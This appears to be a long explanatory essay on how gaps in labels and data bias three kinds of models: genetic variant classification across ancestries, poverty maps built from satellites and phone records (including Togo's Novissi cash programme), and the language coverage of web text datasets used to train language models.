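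Software in the British programme discards variants that are too common and passes on the rest as candidates for review. It passed on about three times as many for East African patients as for north-west European patients, after the researchers allowed for other differences such as whether relatives' DNA was available. The candidates from patients of non-European ancestry were also less likely to turn out to be pathogenic.

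The team checked the candidates against an outside set of 34,701 genomes from people of many ancestries in the UK. Thousands of candidates that were absent or extremely rare in gnomAD were common in this set among people with the same ancestry as the patient. A laboratory with access to those genomes could have set these candidates aside at once.

### How prediction models learn from absence

Many of the hardest variants to judge are missense variants, which change a single amino acid in a protein. To help assess them, laboratories use variant effect predictors, models that estimate how likely a change is to be harmful. The guidelines allow a predictor's score to count as one piece of evidence.

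The predictors differ in what they treat as the correct answer. REVEL and MutPred2 learned from variants that people had already labelled. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, used no clinical labels. Its developers adapted AlphaFold, the company's model of protein structure, and trained it to distinguish variants known to circulate in humans and other primates, which they treated as benign, from variants nobody had observed, which they treated as pathogenic. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a predictor that makes more limited use of population data. Its developers chose "proxy benign" variants partly by their frequency, but used them only in training, not in testing.

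In training data like AlphaMissense's, variants missing from reference databases serve as examples of harmful ones, so a harmless variant that occurs only in East Africa could be mislabeled. A few such errors probably matter little, because the model learns general patterns about which changes a protein can tolerate. They would matter more if they were concentrated in particular genes.

Sharo and colleagues point out that mistaken clinical labels can also spread. A predictor trained on a mislabelled variant may give a similar variant a high score, and a laboratory may then count that score as evidence when it labels the second variant. Reification is strongest if the result is then presented as fact in a patient's report.

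### Are the predictions less accurate for some ancestries?

Pathak, Bora and colleagues argued in *Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors* (2024) that these predictors might be biased by ancestry. According to a summary of their findings by Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (2026), score distributions differed between ancestry groups for some of the models trained or evaluated on labels from databases such as ClinVar and HGMD. The differences were smaller for tools trained without population data. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of such models, makes the stronger claim that predictors trained on clinical labels "systematically over-predict pathogenicity in non-European populations".

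But a difference in scores isn't necessarily an error, because the groups carry different variants. Hoffing and colleagues examined DNA from about 426,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. In genes linked to disease, participants of African ancestry had about 70% more rare missense variants than those of European ancestry. Their variants also tended to lie at positions that have changed more during evolution, where a change is usually less harmful. An accurate predictor should therefore give the two groups' variants different average scores.

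The team measured how reliably REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense scored pathogenic variants above benign ones, using variants labeled in ClinVar or HGMD. Nearly all of the 15 comparisons between Europeans and another group showed a significant difference in accuracy when the team pooled all the variants, but only 5 of 42 did when it limited the comparisons to variants of similar frequency.

Frequency made this difference because the predictors are more accurate on very rare variants. gnomAD has many more Europeans than people from other groups, so it picks up more of their very rare variants, and the European test set ends up with more of the easy cases. Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of very rare variants and 70% of the others, whatever the ancestry. If very rare variants make up 80% of one group's test set and 30% of another's, the overall scores are:

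0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%

The predictor seems ten points worse for the second group, although it is equally accurate for both groups at each frequency. Hoffing and colleagues call this a Simpson's reversal, after the statistical paradox in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within subgroups. The gap in the database makes the predictors look more biased than they are.

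The correction depends on variant frequencies, which are less certain for groups with small samples. If gnomAD holds 1,000 people from a group, the lowest nonzero frequency it can record there is one copy in 2,000, or 0.05%. A variant with a true frequency of 0.005% will usually be missing, and if it does appear, it will look at least ten times as common as it is. Hoffing and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could affect their results. They also had to drop variants missing from gnomAD, which the sampling gap affects most.

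The other difficulty is that the study treats the labels in ClinVar and HGMD as the correct answers. The researchers removed variants that had been in the predictors' training data, so a model could not score well just by memorizing them. But if the labels and a predictor are wrong about the same kinds of variant, they will still agree, much as the weather models agreed with ERA5 about Indian rainfall. Three of the nine authors had helped build MutPred2, though the other two tools performed about as evenly.

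One finding does not depend on the labels of the variants tested. The predictors scored 1.6 to 1.8 variants per person as strong candidates for causing disease, and this number hardly varied with ancestry. This fits earlier research suggesting that all populations carry similar numbers of seriously harmful variants. The number of variants with an inconclusive score did vary, from about 22 to 35 per person, and was highest in people of African ancestry. Even a predictor that is equally accurate for everyone can leave some patients with more inconclusive results, because they have more rare variants.

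Variant effect predictors can also be tested against people's actual traits instead of labels. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* found that AlphaMissense ranked first in both UK Biobank, where over 90% of participants have European ancestry, and All of Us, an American study in which more than half of participants identify as racial or ethnic minorities. That makes it a sensible choice for both, but it could still be less accurate in one than in the other.

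Together, these results make a large accuracy gap unlikely for variants in gnomAD. They do not contradict Pathak and colleagues' finding about scores, and they do not show how well the predictors handle variants missing from gnomAD.

### A test with South African patients

Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines*, tested 54 prediction tools on variants from 100 men with prostate cancer, which was advanced in nearly every case. Fifty of the men were Black South Africans and 50 had European ancestry, 49 of whom were Australian. The researchers used two sets of labels to measure each tool's sensitivity, the share of pathogenic variants it detects.

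With ClinVar's labels, average sensitivity was 0.77 for the African variants and 0.74 for the European ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The second set of labels came from InterVar, a program that applies the American guidelines automatically. With those labels, sensitivity was 0.66 for the African variants and 0.71 for the European ones, a significant difference. AlphaMissense had a much wider gap, with 0.37 for the African variants and 0.53 for the European ones.

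Whether the tools seemed to favour Europeans depended on which labels the researchers took as ground truth, and both sets of labels have problems. The South African men had 1.6 times as many variants in total as the Europeans, but ClinVar listed only 39 of theirs as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, compared with 99 of the Europeans'. InterVar's guidelines use population frequencies and predictors' scores, so its labels are not independent of the databases or the tools. Zhou and colleagues also did not group the rare variants by frequency, so the effect that Hoffing and colleagues describe could explain part of the gap. The AlphaMissense result is still large enough to be worth testing again with better labels.

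### Seen or unseen in popEVE

Harvard Medical School announced in November 2025 that *Nature Genetics* had published a paper on popEVE, a predictor that its makers were already testing in clinical settings. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome* (Orenbuch, Kollasch and colleagues, 2024), explains how it works. popEVE builds on two models that have learned from the proteins of many species which changes evolution tolerates. Such models can predict that a change will damage a protein, but they are poor at predicting whether the damage will matter to the person. Depending on the protein, its loss can kill a child or may have little effect.

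To put all proteins on one scale, popEVE learns how the evolutionary scores relate to whether anyone in UK Biobank carries a variant. It does not use the number of carriers, so a variant that thousands of Europeans carry counts the same as one found in a single participant of African ancestry. The adjustment also depends only on a variant's evolutionary score, so popEVE cannot single out one variant as harmful just because it is missing from UK Biobank.

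This should make the model less sensitive to ancestry, but whether a variant appears in UK Biobank still depends on who took part. About 95% of the participants whom Hoffing and colleagues analysed had European ancestry. Orenbuch and colleagues report that popEVE's scores for rare variants are distributed very similarly across gnomAD's populations, and they see no sign of bias from the mainly European training data. That is encouraging, but similar scores do not prove that popEVE is equally accurate for each population. If rare variants are less harmful on average in some groups, an accurate predictor's scores should differ somewhat between groups. Comparing how often popEVE finds the right diagnosis for patients of different ancestries would be a better test.

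All these methods assume that a variant has one correct label. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* (Schilder, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to assess the same variants within thousands of human genomes from around the world. The models predicted that many variants would be pathogenic in some genetic backgrounds and benign in others. These predictions may be wrong. If they are right, even a complete count of who carries a variant would not be enough to label it, because its effect would depend on the rest of the person's DNA.

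### People who live elsewhere

Much of this evidence comes from people of non-European ancestry who live in the United States or the UK. The mistaken heart reports came from a laboratory in Boston, and Tallman's patients and Hoffing's participants were in the UK. Migrants and their descendants are not a random sample of the places their families came from. The 1000 Genomes Project did sample people in many countries, and Zhou and colleagues studied a small sample of 50 South African men.

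Research from Africa itself is scarce. *Exploring Health Care Disparities in Genetic Testing and Research for Hereditary Cardiomyopathy* cites a review that searched for genetic studies of inherited heart-muscle diseases in Africa. The review found four studies on one of the rarer types, a single study on another and none on a third. Zhou and colleagues note that gnomAD now holds 37,545 genomes of African ancestry but still lacks southern Africans.

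Finding the more common missing variants would not require enormous samples. By the formula above, sampling 300 people from a population gives a 95% chance of seeing a variant with a frequency of 0.5%, and sampling 1,500 gives the same chance at 0.1%. Seeing a variant once does not prove it harmless, so researchers also need to know whether the people who carry it are healthy. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian collection of genomes from more than 3,000 healthy people over 75, but know of no equivalent for sub-Saharan Africa.

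## Poverty maps drawn from satellites and phone records

Many governments do not know where their poorest citizens live. Where most people farm or work informally, officials have no payslips or tax returns, and surveys are expensive. *Enhancing the KidSat Model* (Ip, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of African countries ran fewer than two national surveys of consumption between 2000 and 2016. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to fill the gap with machine learning. They train a model to recognise poverty in satellite images or phone records from places with a survey, then use it to estimate poverty in places without one.

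### From possessions to a wealth score

Economists often measure poverty by consumption, the value of what a household eats, buys and uses. To record it, a Togolese survey in 2018 and 2019 asked about more than 200 kinds of spending in interviews of about three hours. Asking whether a family owns a radio is much quicker, so many surveys use possessions as a proxy. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the US aid agency USAID funded for four decades, have covered more than 90 countries and supply most of the labels for poverty maps of Africa.

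Researchers turn the list of possessions into one number, the asset wealth index, with principal component analysis, a method for condensing many measurements into a few. Each item adds one term to a household's score:

score = sum over all items of w × (a − p) ÷ s

Here a is 1 if the household owns the item and 0 if not, p is the share of households that own it, s = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of a, and w is the item's weight. The method picks the weights that spread the scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Items that households tend to own together get large weights.

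Suppose a survey covers only radios, toilets and motorcycles. Half the households have a radio, a fifth have a toilet and a fifth have a motorcycle. Having a toilet and having a motorcycle have a correlation of 0.35, while having a radio is only weakly correlated with either (0.1). The weights are then 1/3 for the radio and 2/3 each for the toilet and the motorcycle.

| Household owns | Radio | Toilet | Motorcycle | Score |
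|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Radio only | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Motorcycle only | −0.33 | −0.33 | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| All three | +0.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +3.00 |

This calculation finds a pattern in what people own, without using data on money or food, and researchers interpret the pattern as wealth. If the motorcycle's owner loses work and starts skipping meals, the score stays at 0.67 until the family sells the motorcycle.

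The score also depends on which items the survey asks about. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) built one index for Togo from 24 items and another from 10. The shorter index was much coarser because toilets, radios and motorcycles dominated it.

### From the score to a map

DHS interviewers visit households in clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Researchers average the scores in each cluster and label a satellite image of the area with that average. The model learns which visible features, such as roads, buildings and lights at night, go with high scores. Phone-based models instead use records of when people call, for how long and through which tower.

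Researchers commonly call the asset score "ground truth". In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT compare images of 608 places and graded its ranking against the DHS asset score. The rank correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.78 for a model trained for the task. Neither figure measures how well the models find people who cannot afford enough to eat.

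### Seventeen of 25 in Sri Lanka

In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (September 2026), Algama, Chandana and colleagues compared an asset score with an estimate of consumption. They computed the score from Sri Lanka's 2012 census for 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest administrative units. They then trained models to find the poorest divisions from 2013 phone records and satellite data.

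The main measure was recall. If a programme can serve a quarter of the divisions, recall is the share of the poorest quarter that the model selects. Choosing at random would give 25%. Choosing the places darkest at night gave 45%, and the best models reached 83%. Among Sri Lanka's 331 larger units, the model found 86% of the 25 poorest.

All these figures measure agreement with the asset score. The World Bank and Sri Lanka's statistics department had used the census and a household spending survey to estimate the share of people in each of the 331 units whose consumption was below the poverty line. The 25 units with the lowest asset scores included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption. A programme that used the asset score to choose 25 units would have missed the other eight even if a model had predicted the score perfectly.

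The study did not compare the model with the consumption estimates directly, and multiplying the two percentages does not show how closely they agree. If a model finds 21 of the 25 poorest units by assets, it could find anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 25 poorest by consumption, depending on which four it misses and which four it lists instead.

The consumption estimates also contain errors. They draw on the same census as the asset score, so two fully independent measures might agree even less. Which measure is better depends on the programme's purpose. The asset score reflects possessions built up over years, so it may suit a programme against long-term deprivation, while consumption matters more for emergency food aid.

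The labels also omitted urban poverty. Algama and colleagues counted a division as poor if its asset score was below −3, and all 1,925 divisions below that line were rural. The model was therefore trained without any examples of poor city neighbourhoods. The researchers point out that this does not mean Sri Lanka has no such neighbourhoods.

### Why random test splits flatter a model

Neighbouring villages tend to be about equally poor. If researchers split villages at random into a training set and a test set, most test villages will have close neighbours in the training set, and a model can do well on the test by estimating that each village is about as poor as its neighbours. This doesn't work in a region without any survey, because the training set has no villages there.

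Algama and colleagues therefore kept all the villages in each of the 331 larger units on the same side of the split. Recall was 82.9%, compared with 87.0% for a random split. The difference is modest, but the test was still fairly easy because neighbouring units can also resemble each other. When the team held out a whole province and trained on the other eight, recall ranged from 94% in Western Province to 46% in Northern Province, which the civil war had badly affected. A random split is a reasonable test for filling in gaps between surveyed villages, but the provincial results are more relevant to mapping unsurveyed regions.

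### Why the poorest look less poor

Suppose places with dirt roads and scattered metal roofs have asset scores anywhere from 5 to 35. A model that sees such an image will keep its average error low by guessing near the middle, which is too high for the poorest of these places and too low for the richest. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the effect with a simple formula, in which k is usually less than 1:

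predicted score = k × true score + m + random error

If the average score is 32, k might be 0.75, which would make m 8. On average, the model then predicts 15.5 for a village with a true score of 10, and 60.5 for a neighbourhood with a true score of 70. If the poverty line is 15, the village is wrongly classified as not poor. Aid also looks less useful, because a programme that raises scores by 8 points seems to raise them by only 6.

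Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud estimate k and m from surveyed places left out of the model's training data, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. This turns 15.5 back into 10. They also propose a more flexible correction, and both corrections did at least as well as existing methods in tests on African DHS data. But the simple version leaves the order of places unchanged, so it makes no difference to a programme that serves the poorest quarter. It also assumes that the programme under study does not affect the model's errors. This could be false for a programme that gave out metal roofs, because the roofs could make a village look richer in satellite images than it had become.

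*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that satellite maps of several countries overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in cities. When places were ranked by estimated wealth, rural areas ranked too rich in five countries, including India and Kenya, but too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. When the researchers added random errors to the survey scores instead of using satellites, rural areas again ranked too rich in most countries, often by more. Any imprecise measure of wealth can therefore cause this problem.

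### Who drops out

Phone records leave out people who have no phone. In Togo's 2018–19 survey, 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women owned one. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 a day per adult, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. A model trained on the first group has data on few of the poorest households. People who share phones or use another network may also be poorly represented, and Algama and colleagues warn that averaging their neighbours' records does not correct this.

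Satellite images cover every roof, but the poverty labels used to train mapping models still come from surveys. According to the review *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), surveys are often sparse where deprivation is most severe. Displaced people are especially easy to miss, because a survey that draws its sample from an old census will not include a camp that formed later. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from humanitarian settings. Without such data, nobody can measure how inaccurate a poverty map is for a camp.

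### Togo's Novissi programme

The main reply to these criticisms is that governments without such maps still have to choose whom to help, and often use cruder rules. Togo in 2020 is the best-documented example.

That April, the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) to give cash to people who had lost income in the COVID-19 lockdown. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. The first phase used a recent voter list, which gave people's occupations, to pay informal workers around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received roughly $20 a month through their phones.

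The government then wanted to use money from the charity GiveDirectly to reach poor people in the countryside. It chose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, using a satellite map made by a model trained on DHS data from neighbouring countries. Aiken and colleagues then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in these areas and trained a second model to estimate poverty from phone records. There was enough money for 29% of the people who registered, so the programme paid those the second model ranked poorest.

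The researchers compared this method with others by exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that a method leaves out, for both the 100 cantons and a hypothetical nationwide programme.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons, by satellite map | 67% | 52% |
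| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Asset index* | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score* | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test* | no data | 37% |

*These methods need a register of households, which Togo did not have.

The phone-based method wrongly excluded more than half of the poorest people in the 100 cantons, but every other available method excluded more. The rule from the first phase did worse than a lottery, since many of the poorest were farmers. The satellite map alone was only slightly better than a lottery in these cantons, perhaps because it had already been used to choose them, which left less variation for it to detect.

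The advantage mostly disappears across the whole country. Giving the money to farm workers would have excluded slightly fewer of the poorest and required no phone records. A proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from a few facts about it, would have done much better, although Aiken and colleagues warn that the test's 37% figure is optimistic because they fitted and tested it on the same survey.

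So the reply to critics is sound for rural Togo in 2020, when the government had little time and no register. It is a weaker argument for relying on such models permanently, because a register could do better. Aiken and colleagues recommend phone data as a supplement to traditional methods, mainly for crises.

For the 100 cantons, the researchers could not measure consumption over the phone, so they defined "poorest" by a proxy means test, which explained only 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. The same test supplied the training labels for the phone model, which could have given the model an unfair advantage. To check for this, the team repeated the national comparison with the test as the ground truth. All the methods looked more accurate, but the phone model improved little relative to the others. The ranking of the methods is therefore probably right, but the 53% figure is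 less certain.

The table also covers only people with phones. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of them eventually succeeded, after four tries on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest. If these shares were independent, only about 14% of the poorest voters would have received money. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But that comparison also leaves out people without phones, who included most women in rural areas.

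Models that estimate poverty from phone records also go out of date quickly. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the poorest fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

### The supply of new labels

Such models need new surveys to stay current. In early 2025, the Trump administration cancelled the DHS contract, which was worth $236.8 million and should have run until 2029 (Jerving, 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament (2026).

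The Gates Foundation provided $39 million that July to fund the programme until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the existing data online and helps finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries. By May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The DHS Program expects to release more data soon, including from Togo, Kenya and Nigeria. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud were too pessimistic in 2025 when they thought new DHS data were unlikely.

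But the programme has shrunk. It has stopped most of its training and technical support for national statistics offices and paused the revision of its questionnaire, and some countries have postponed their surveys. The supply of labels is also becoming less even. India published results from nearly 679,000 households in 2026, while the cuts had left surveys unfinished across much of Africa and South Asia (Ray, *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys*, 2026). Côte d'Ivoire is running a survey with UNICEF's support and had collected 37.8% of the data by July (Connectionivoirienne, *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)*, 2026). A United Nations task force plans to propose longer-term solutions in March 2027.

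Tan and colleagues estimate that a DHS survey of one country costs $1.5–2 million, up to half of Novissi's $4 million rural budget. If a country skips a survey, its satellite map shows no gap, because the model still estimates every square using older labels.

### Maps that state their uncertainty

A map can at least show how far off each estimate might be. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite model trained on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. For each neighbourhood, the model predicts a range on an asset index from 0 to 100 instead of a single score. The researchers check these predictions against surveyed neighbourhoods held back from training, and widen the ranges until 90% contain the true score.

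The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, about as much as the best earlier models, but its median range was 28.7 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average score, runs from 18 to 47 and includes about 40% of all the neighbourhoods. Homes at the low end have basic floors and few goods, while those at the high end have televisions and refrigerators. Earlier maps of similar accuracy must have been about as uncertain, but most users saw only a single number for each place.

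The uncertainty matters most when a programme has a cut-off. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates wrongly placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. Both error rates fell to 5% when the researchers left unclear cases, 31% of neighbourhoods, undecided.

A government could send interviewers only to the undecided places. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid to each eligible neighbourhood than either surveying everywhere or paying everyone. However, the comparison put full surveys at a disadvantage because the simulated budget equalled the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, which would have left no money for aid. With a larger budget, the advantage over a full survey would be smaller.

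The error limits hold only if the held-back neighbourhoods resemble the places where the government uses the map, so Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region. The limits apply on average, so the error rate for a particular group, such as people in camps, could be much higher. They also apply only to the asset index, so a village where families own radios and motorcycles but have run out of food could still count, with high confidence, as not poor.

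## Which languages survive the making of a web text dataset

The surveys behind poverty maps aim to cover a whole country, but language models learn from whatever people have put on the web, minus what developers discard. If a language is lost in this process, the model isn't trained to predict any text in it during pretraining. A page labeled with the wrong language makes that language look better covered than it is.

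Software discards most of the text that is left out of a web dataset. Developers collect pages, sort them by language, remove duplicates, filter out what looks like bad writing and decide how much of each language to use. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe each step in *FineWeb2*, for an open dataset covering more than 1,000 languages other than English. They tested many of their choices by training small models on different versions of the data.

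### What the crawler collects

Web text datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that regularly copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Its June 2026 crawl collected 2.10 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026). A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it tends to miss pages that few others link to. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, reports that 67 volunteers helped add over 4,700 non-English addresses to the starting list. That is a very small number compared with the 479 million new addresses in the June crawl, though each can lead to many more pages.

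Many languages have little text for a crawler to find. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000 or so living languages lack support across mainstream devices, browsers and applications. People who cannot easily type their language write few web pages in it.

The table compares speakers with pages. The first four rows come from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), which used Common Crawl data from July 2025. The crawl shares for Gujarati and Amharic are Common Crawl statistics from August 2026, quoted in Keenable's automatically generated report *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*.

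| Language | Share of world population | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 15% | 5% (all Chinese) |
| Hindi | 7.6% | too small to be listed separately |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Gujarati | about 0.8% (native speakers) | 0.0127% |
| Amharic | about 0.4% (native speakers) | 0.0046% |

In a crawl the size of June's, these shares would mean nearly two English pages for every three English speakers, but one Gujarati page for every 250 native speakers and one Amharic page for every 360. Japanese has about the same share of pages as Chinese, so the number of speakers alone does not explain the gap.

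In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted the number of speakers against the number of web addresses for many languages. It concluded that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. CC-100, an open dataset from 2020 drawn from Common Crawl, has the same pattern. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists the CC-100 files as 15 gigabytes for Finnish, 2.5 for Hindi and 0.06 for Hausa. Finnish has about five million speakers, and Hindi has more than a hundred times as many.

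Text also represents languages less evenly than video does. The World Bank's 2025 report puts Hindi at 7.6% of YouTube videos, the same as Hindi speakers' share of the world's population, and English at only 21%. Hindi speakers are online, but a text dataset contains little of what they make.

### Deciding what language a page is in

Even the shares in the table are estimates by a program. Common Crawl labels its pages with a detector that can identify 160 languages. It labels a page in any other language as "unknown" or as the wrong language.

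A language identifier is a small classifier that gives each page one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. Most rely on short runs of letters, because larger models would be too slow for billions of pages. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages, over an older identifier with 176. The older one did slightly better on the lower-resource languages they tested, but it could not identify most of the others because it had no labels for them.

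Language identifiers make many of their mistakes between closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026), a collection of hard test cases, includes the sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. It cites two earlier studies in which mistaking a small language for its bigger relative was among the most frequent errors. An identifier can also confuse one language with many others. In tests described in *ConLID* (2025), one identifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 different languages.

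When pages in a small language go under a bigger language's label, the small language loses text. The opposite mistake fills its dataset with text in other languages, and even a very low error rate can do this. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in one small language. The identifier finds 90% of those, and wrongly gives the same label to 0.006% of all the other pages:

correct pages: 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000

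wrong pages: 0.00006 × 1,000,000,000 = 60,000

share correct: 9,000 ÷ 69,000 = 13%

The 0.006% is GlotLID's average error rate in the tests in *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). On a test set with 300 lines in each of 1,351 languages, the same error rates would make about 92% of the labels correct. A developer who looked only at the test would not know that most of the small language's dataset was not in that language.

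Penedo and colleagues found that text in a larger related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data. To detect this, they listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then counted the documents containing none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. The researchers removed those documents from the affected languages unless the web address pointed to the language, for example by including its name. They made this exception because the word lists were too strict for some languages, such as pidgins based on English.

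An earlier audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer and colleagues, 2022), manually reviewed samples from 205 single-language collections in five widely used datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, yet developers who counted languages by their labels would have counted these as covered. In many others, less than half the sentences were acceptable.

### Testing the identifiers on real web text

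Developers usually test language identifiers on clean text, such as professional translations. For CommonLID, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked volunteers to mark which parts of real web pages were in their own language, which produced 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages and varieties. They then scored eight identifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if an identifier finds most of a language's lines and rarely mislabels other lines as that language.

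Counting only the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean translations and 68.6 on the web lines. The two tests contain different languages, so web text alone does not explain the drop. Most of the other identifiers also scored much lower on the web lines.

Nobody can search billions of pages by hand for a rare language, so the researchers who built the web test used existing language identifiers to choose which pages to show the volunteers. Text that no identifier recognised therefore had little chance of being in the test, and some volunteers ran out of pages to label.

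Many pages in other languages contain stray English lines, and the team used a simple program to remove them. The program misclassified so many lines of Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic as English that the researchers had to exempt those languages. Someone who ran the same clean-up without checking the results would have deleted a good deal of genuine Pidgin and Shona.

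Language identifiers can also mislabel text in widely used languages. Common Crawl's blog post *CommonLID* (2026) describes an English reference to an article on how Nigeria's 36 states got their names. The reference begins with the Nigerian author's name, and an identifier labelled it Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Another identifier classed a greeting from a French blog, written in alternating capital and small letters, as not language at all.

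A confidence threshold removes doubtful pages, but it costs some languages far more than others. Some datasets use one threshold for every language, such as 70%. Penedo and colleagues set theirs separately:

threshold = median confidence − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

The best models came from thresholds above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian, but about 0.3 for Swahili. Even 0.3 removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili, and 0.7 would have removed more. The pages removed at 0.3 were probably worse on average, since the model improved without them, but a genuine Swahili page can also get an uncertain score because it is informal or mixes languages.

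### Removing copies

The web is full of near-identical pages, and developers usually keep one of each. FineWeb2's method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If two documents share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance that the program treats them as copies is:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That comes to about 5% for documents that share half their sequences, 77% for those that share three quarters and almost 100% for those that share nine tenths. A small language whose web text is mostly copied scripture or pages built from one template could lose much of it at this step.

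The method also requires splitting text into words, which is difficult in languages written without spaces, such as Thai. For languages without their own word-splitting program, Penedo and colleagues used the program for the most closely related language that had one.

Their tests give little reason to think that removing copies harms low-resource languages in particular. Doing so generally improved the models, by amounts not clearly related to how much text a language had. But they tested only nine languages, and even those with less text, such as Swahili and Telugu, have far more than most languages in the dataset.

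### A filter for "quality"

The next step removes text that developers consider poor. One common way is to train a classifier on text that someone has chosen as good. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020. The good examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. The other examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words distinguish the two groups, then gave every page in the crawl a score s between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept pages partly at random, by a rule that works out as:

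chance of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − s)⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. At 0.9 the chance of staying was 42%, at 0.5 it was 2.6%, and at 0 it was 0.2%. A well-written page could therefore disappear because its vocabulary was only moderately similar to that of the chosen sources. Nobody had labelled the crawled pages as bad, and some of them were surely excellent. "Quality" here means resemblance to the sources OpenAI picked, and the people who wrote and linked to those sources were not representative of the world's English speakers.

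In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not match other notions of quality, such as a news source's factual reliability. Because the student articles all came from the United States, the study could not measure how the filter scores Indian or Nigerian English.

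*AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters using pages on which website owners describe themselves, including where they are. It found that some of the quality classifiers mostly selected by topic. The clearest geographical loss came from the language identifiers, which failed to recognise English from some regions as English. For regional varieties of English, language identification may therefore matter as much as quality filtering.

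FineWeb2 uses rules instead of a quality classifier. A rule might remove a document with too much repetition or unusually short words. Limits designed for English would be wrong for Chinese, where words have fewer characters, or German, where they have more. Penedo and colleagues adapted the limits to each language, and trained 207 small models to compare ways of doing so. One method they adopted sets a limit so that it would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia.

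Filtering improved the models in all nine test languages, which is a good reason to filter. But the experiments measured model performance and did not track whose pages the filters removed. A dialect could disappear from the data without lowering scores on a test written in the standard language.

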